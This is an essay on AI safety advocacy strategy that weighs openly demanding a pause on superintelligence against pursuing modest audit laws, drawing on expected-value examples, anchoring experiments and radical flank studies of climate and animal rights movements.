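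It is harder to show that the experts' silence mattered much to anyone outside the field. Most Americans polled on superintelligence wanted to wait for proof of safety, regardless of what the experts had said. Several of those experts had also been quite open about the danger. In autumn 2023 ControlAI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London showing videos of Christiano putting the overall chance of doom at 50 per cent and Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us". According to one reply to Leahy and Gabe, company heads who acknowledge the risk have made campaigning far easier than it would have been if the industry's leaders had called the risk science fiction.

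### What a known wish for a pause costs

The pragmatists whom Leahy and Gabe criticise argue that a busy official judges a group partly by the most extreme thing she has heard it ask for. If she knows that it wants a pause, she may suspect that its audit bill is only the first step, and she may trust even its good advice less. They conclude that asking for a pause lowers the group's chance of getting audits and barely raises its chance of getting a pause.

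How much this should matter to a group depends on how much better it thinks a pause would be. Suppose an audit law is worth 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, but the chance falls to 30 per cent if the group says openly that it wants a pause. Being open then lowers the expected value of the audit law by 1. If a pause is worth 100, being open is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of a pause by more than one percentage point. If a pause is worth only 20, being open has to raise that chance by more than five points. Two groups can therefore agree about how officials behave and still disagree about whether to say openly that they want a pause.

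People who work with officials tend to take seriously the drawbacks of holding back. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ says she used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Gabe make in the post it discusses. After moving to Washington, she had more sympathy for people who work with the government and thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She still agreed that people who hold back their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest. The dialogue also warns that an advocate who balances AI's immense risks against its immense potential may leave a listener with no idea how worried the advocate is.

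Events since then suggest that asking for a prohibition damages a group's credibility, but often not severely. The Future of Life Institute called for one and was still included on the joint letter to the Senate. ControlAI did too, and British parliamentarians still backed its milder statement. Neither case shows how a civil servant drafting a bill would treat such a group, and the pragmatists mainly fear losing the trust of these officials.

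### Better judgement through a better audience

Asking for less may also affect how well a person thinks. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) argues this from his own work. He leads Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI models safely even if they can't be trusted. He uses "moderates" for people who, like him, look for measures that AI companies could adopt fairly easily, and "radicals" for people, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI, who seek burdensome restrictions.

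His argument is mostly about audiences. He spends his time trying to persuade company staff who know a great deal about AI and will notice a weak argument and think less of him for it, so he has a strong incentive to be well informed. He expects to learn from these conversations, and he doesn't have to chase attention, sound more confident than he is, or ally himself with activists who agree with him for unrelated reasons. Radicals mostly address policymakers and the public, who know little about the subject and listen only briefly, so they spend their time working out what will grab attention and rarely get good corrections.

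He adds that a specific request is a useful test of an ally, because a company either adopts the measure or doesn't. He admits that people who only pretended to agree have fooled moderates too.

The accountability experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed support part of this, since a well-informed audience helps. But the experiments also show that people drift towards opinions they know their audience holds. Most people who work for AI companies want to go on building AI. Such an audience is likely to catch technical mistakes and much less likely to question whether development should continue. Shlegeris concedes that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, and he thinks working inside one is a considerably greater risk to a person's judgement.

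Yudkowsky replied by citing past forecasts. Moderates around Open Philanthropy had put the median date for AGI at about 2050, and one well-known report had estimated the risk at 5 per cent. In his view, people become moderates by believing whatever sounds reasonable to their colleagues, but what sounds reasonable has no effect on what happens. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had defended moderate strategies. For example, a voter with outlandish opinions can sensibly vote for whichever mainstream party seems less bad. A third warned against calling outcomes obvious in hindsight, since a correct prediction is evidence of good judgement only if somebody wrote it down beforehand.

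In the same reply, Yudkowsky said that the 5 per cent report gave only an 80 per cent chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Readers pointed out that the figure was for whether there would be strong incentives to build a more narrowly defined kind of system, and he accepted the correction. This is the benefit Shlegeris describes, but here a radical received it. Contact with informed critics seems to help, and a group can seek or avoid that contact whether it wants a ban or audits. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, sets specific limits on chips and computing power that critics can check. A lobbyist who discusses a modest bill only with overworked congressional aides gets no better scrutiny than a protester does.

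Shlegeris says that his two categories are probably misleading, and that he has mostly treated being a moderate as the same thing as working with people at AI companies. Encode, for example, is moderate in how much it demands, but it mainly addresses legislators, and some of the companies that Shlegeris talks to have opposed its bills.

### Opening high

A group may also demand a lot to end up with more. Negotiators call this anchoring, because the first number proposed pulls the final one towards it.

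Let existing policy be 0 and a complete halt be 10, and suppose an official starts by offering 2. If she always splits the difference, a group that demands 4 gets 3 and a group that demands 10 gets 6. But she may decide that anyone who asks for 10 isn't worth talking to, in which case the group gets nothing. If she always negotiates over a demand of 4, the demand of 10 is better only when the chance that she walks away is below 50 per cent:

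| Chance that she walks away from a demand of 10 | Average result of demanding 10 | Result of demanding 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 3 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 3 |

This treats a result of 6 as twice as good as a result of 3. For a group like MIRI, which seems to see little value in anything much short of a halt, neither result is worth bargaining for.

An advocacy group that rejects a compromise ends up with nothing only if it gets no later chance to pass a bill. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then signed the smaller SB 53. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look reasonable by comparison, but nobody knows what he would have signed if SB 1047 had never existed.

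The best-known experiment on retreating from a large request suggests that the tactic works better when the same person makes both requests. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported asking students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over two years. Everyone refused. When the same person then asked them to help with a single two-hour trip to the zoo, half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who heard only the smaller request. In a second experiment a different person made the smaller request, and only about one in ten agreed. The samples were small, and doing a stranger a favour is very different from passing an AI law. Still, the result suggests that people return a concession to the person who made it, so a group asking for audits should not rely on another group's demand for a ban to win it goodwill.

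Campaigners who hope that an extreme demand will shift the debate sometimes cite Extinction Rebellion, which wanted Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025. In June 2019 Parliament adopted a target of 2050. But the government had asked its climate advisers about a net zero target in October 2018, shortly before the group launched, so the group's demand cannot have started the process. The demand may have made the 2050 target easier to pass.

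### Radical flanks

A radical flank effect occurs when a movement's extreme groups change how much support its moderate groups receive. The extreme groups can help the moderates by making them look reasonable in comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines named the effect in 1984 after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. He found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as radical ones became prominent.

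A group can be extreme in its tactics, in its demands, or in both. Most research doesn't separate the two, which makes it hard to apply to AI. PauseAI and ControlAI make extreme demands but rely on meetings, letters and lawful protest. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is the main exception among the groups discussed here.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) separated the effects of demands and tactics in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first experiment, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to eating animals. The group used either peaceful marches or tactics such as blocking traffic and pouring blood over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate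 group. The table shows average support for both groups, where higher numbers mean more support. The figures in the bottom right cell average the results that the researchers reported for each combination.

| | Moderate tactics → extreme tactics | Moderate demand → extreme demand |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the first group | 3.94 → 2.99 | 4.46 → 2.53 |
| Support for the moderate group | 5.01 → 5.25 | 5.11 → 5.15 |

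Extreme tactics hurt the group that used them and slightly helped the moderate one. An extreme demand did about twice as much harm to the group that made it and had no detectable effect on support for the moderate one. The second experiment, on climate groups, showed the same pattern. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 when the other group damaged property and threw stones, but did not change significantly when the other group demanded an end to all fossil fuel use within a year.

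The gain from extreme tactics was small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge encourages participants to contrast them. The tactics made the moderate group more popular but did not change participants' views on the wider cause, so support for the group's policies did not grow.

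*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, *Global Environmental Psychology*, 2024) reports two further experiments in which participants read invented newspaper articles about two groups. The groups were both peaceful, both violent, or one of each.

- In a British study with 485 participants, about sustainable catering at a university, support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent (an effect of 0.50 standard deviations).
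- In an American study with 455 participants, about fracking, the peaceful group made no significant gain overall, although people who sympathised with environmentalism did support it more. The violent group lost support, from 2.70 to 1.91 (0.54 standard deviations), when the group beside it was peaceful.

The groups in these experiments used different methods but made the same demands, so the experiments did not test whether a call for a ban helps a call for audits.

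There is less evidence from real protests. Social Change Lab, a British research organisation, surveyed 1,741 people just before Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London in November 2022, and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become supportive of Friends of the Earth, which is what a helpful flank effect would produce.

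But the survey had no comparison group, and the COP27 climate summit took place during the same weeks. Someone who began to follow climate news because of the summit might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without one causing the other. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated, if anything, with slightly less support for climate policies. There were also weak signs that sceptics became more sceptical and supporters more supportive.

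Evidence from the German press is similarly mixed. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation increased, articles over the following weeks were more favourable towards the school-strike movement Fridays for Future than otherwise expected. Comments at left-leaning outlets were also more favourable, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The benefits did not last. An AI safety group that needs Republican votes would have to worry about the reaction of right-leaning readers.

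*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) looked at the group's whole three-year campaign and found that it had not turned the public against Britain's net zero policies and had drawn attention to the group's particular demand, an end to new oil and gas licences. The press mostly wrote about disruption and crime, and the term "eco-zealots" appeared in 1,353 articles that mentioned the group. The group stopped its disruptive protests in March 2025 and claimed to have won.

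Just Stop Oil had extreme tactics and a fairly narrow demand. PauseAI has the opposite combination, so the British evidence is of little use for predicting its effect. None of these studies concerns AI. The most relevant finding for a group like PauseAI is Simpson and colleagues' on extreme demands, which gives little reason to expect that calling for a pause will make the public like Encode more. The finding does not show whether such a call moves legislators, who bargain over demands as part of their job and may notice them more than survey participants do.

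### Dividing the work

If extreme and moderate groups help each other, the movement as a whole doesn't have to choose between them. Hubinger, who had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, wrote in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigning for a pause was great because it builds public support for regulation. His only complaint was that the campaigners had no coherent policy, and he proposed scaling policies as one. Shlegeris likewise says he is excited about many radical projects and works as a moderate mostly because it suits him better.

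The example with the official shows when this works. An audit group that demands 4 when she offers 2 will get 3. Suppose that protests for a halt persuade her to start at 3, so that the audit group gets 3.5. She may instead decide that everyone in AI safety wants a halt and refuse to deal with any of them, which leaves the audit group with nothing. The protests help the audit group on average only if the chance that she refuses is below one in seven. The arrangement is fragile if officials can't tell the groups apart, and an opponent of both has good reason to present them as the same.

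A moderate group can protect itself by criticising the extreme one, and Simpson and colleagues suggest that this might strengthen the contrast that helps the moderates. But the same contrast can also harm the extreme group. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, people judged the violent group more harshly when it appeared alongside a peaceful one. If demands work the same way as methods, which nobody has shown, then Leahy and Gabe were right that every "pragmatic middle ground" makes a moratorium look worse.

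Tegmark wants the public to see a sharp division between people who would race to build superintelligence safely and people who would not race at all. He associates the first camp with voluntary commitments and the second with binding standards. Some commenters thought this would entrench the two sides, and one pointed out that it obscures the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. His account of the camps' policies has also become less accurate, because by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for mandatory rules. Encode fits neither camp well, since it wants binding standards but has not demanded an end to the race.

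The Future of Life Institute makes both the smaller and the larger demand itself, so a senator can know what it would accept now and what it would prefer. This meets Leahy and Gabe's objection more fully than dividing the demands between groups does, because a group that asks for audits while its staff privately want a halt, and leaves it to PauseAI to say so, is still doing what they objected to in 2023. But the institute can't present itself as the reasonable alternative to people who want a ban.
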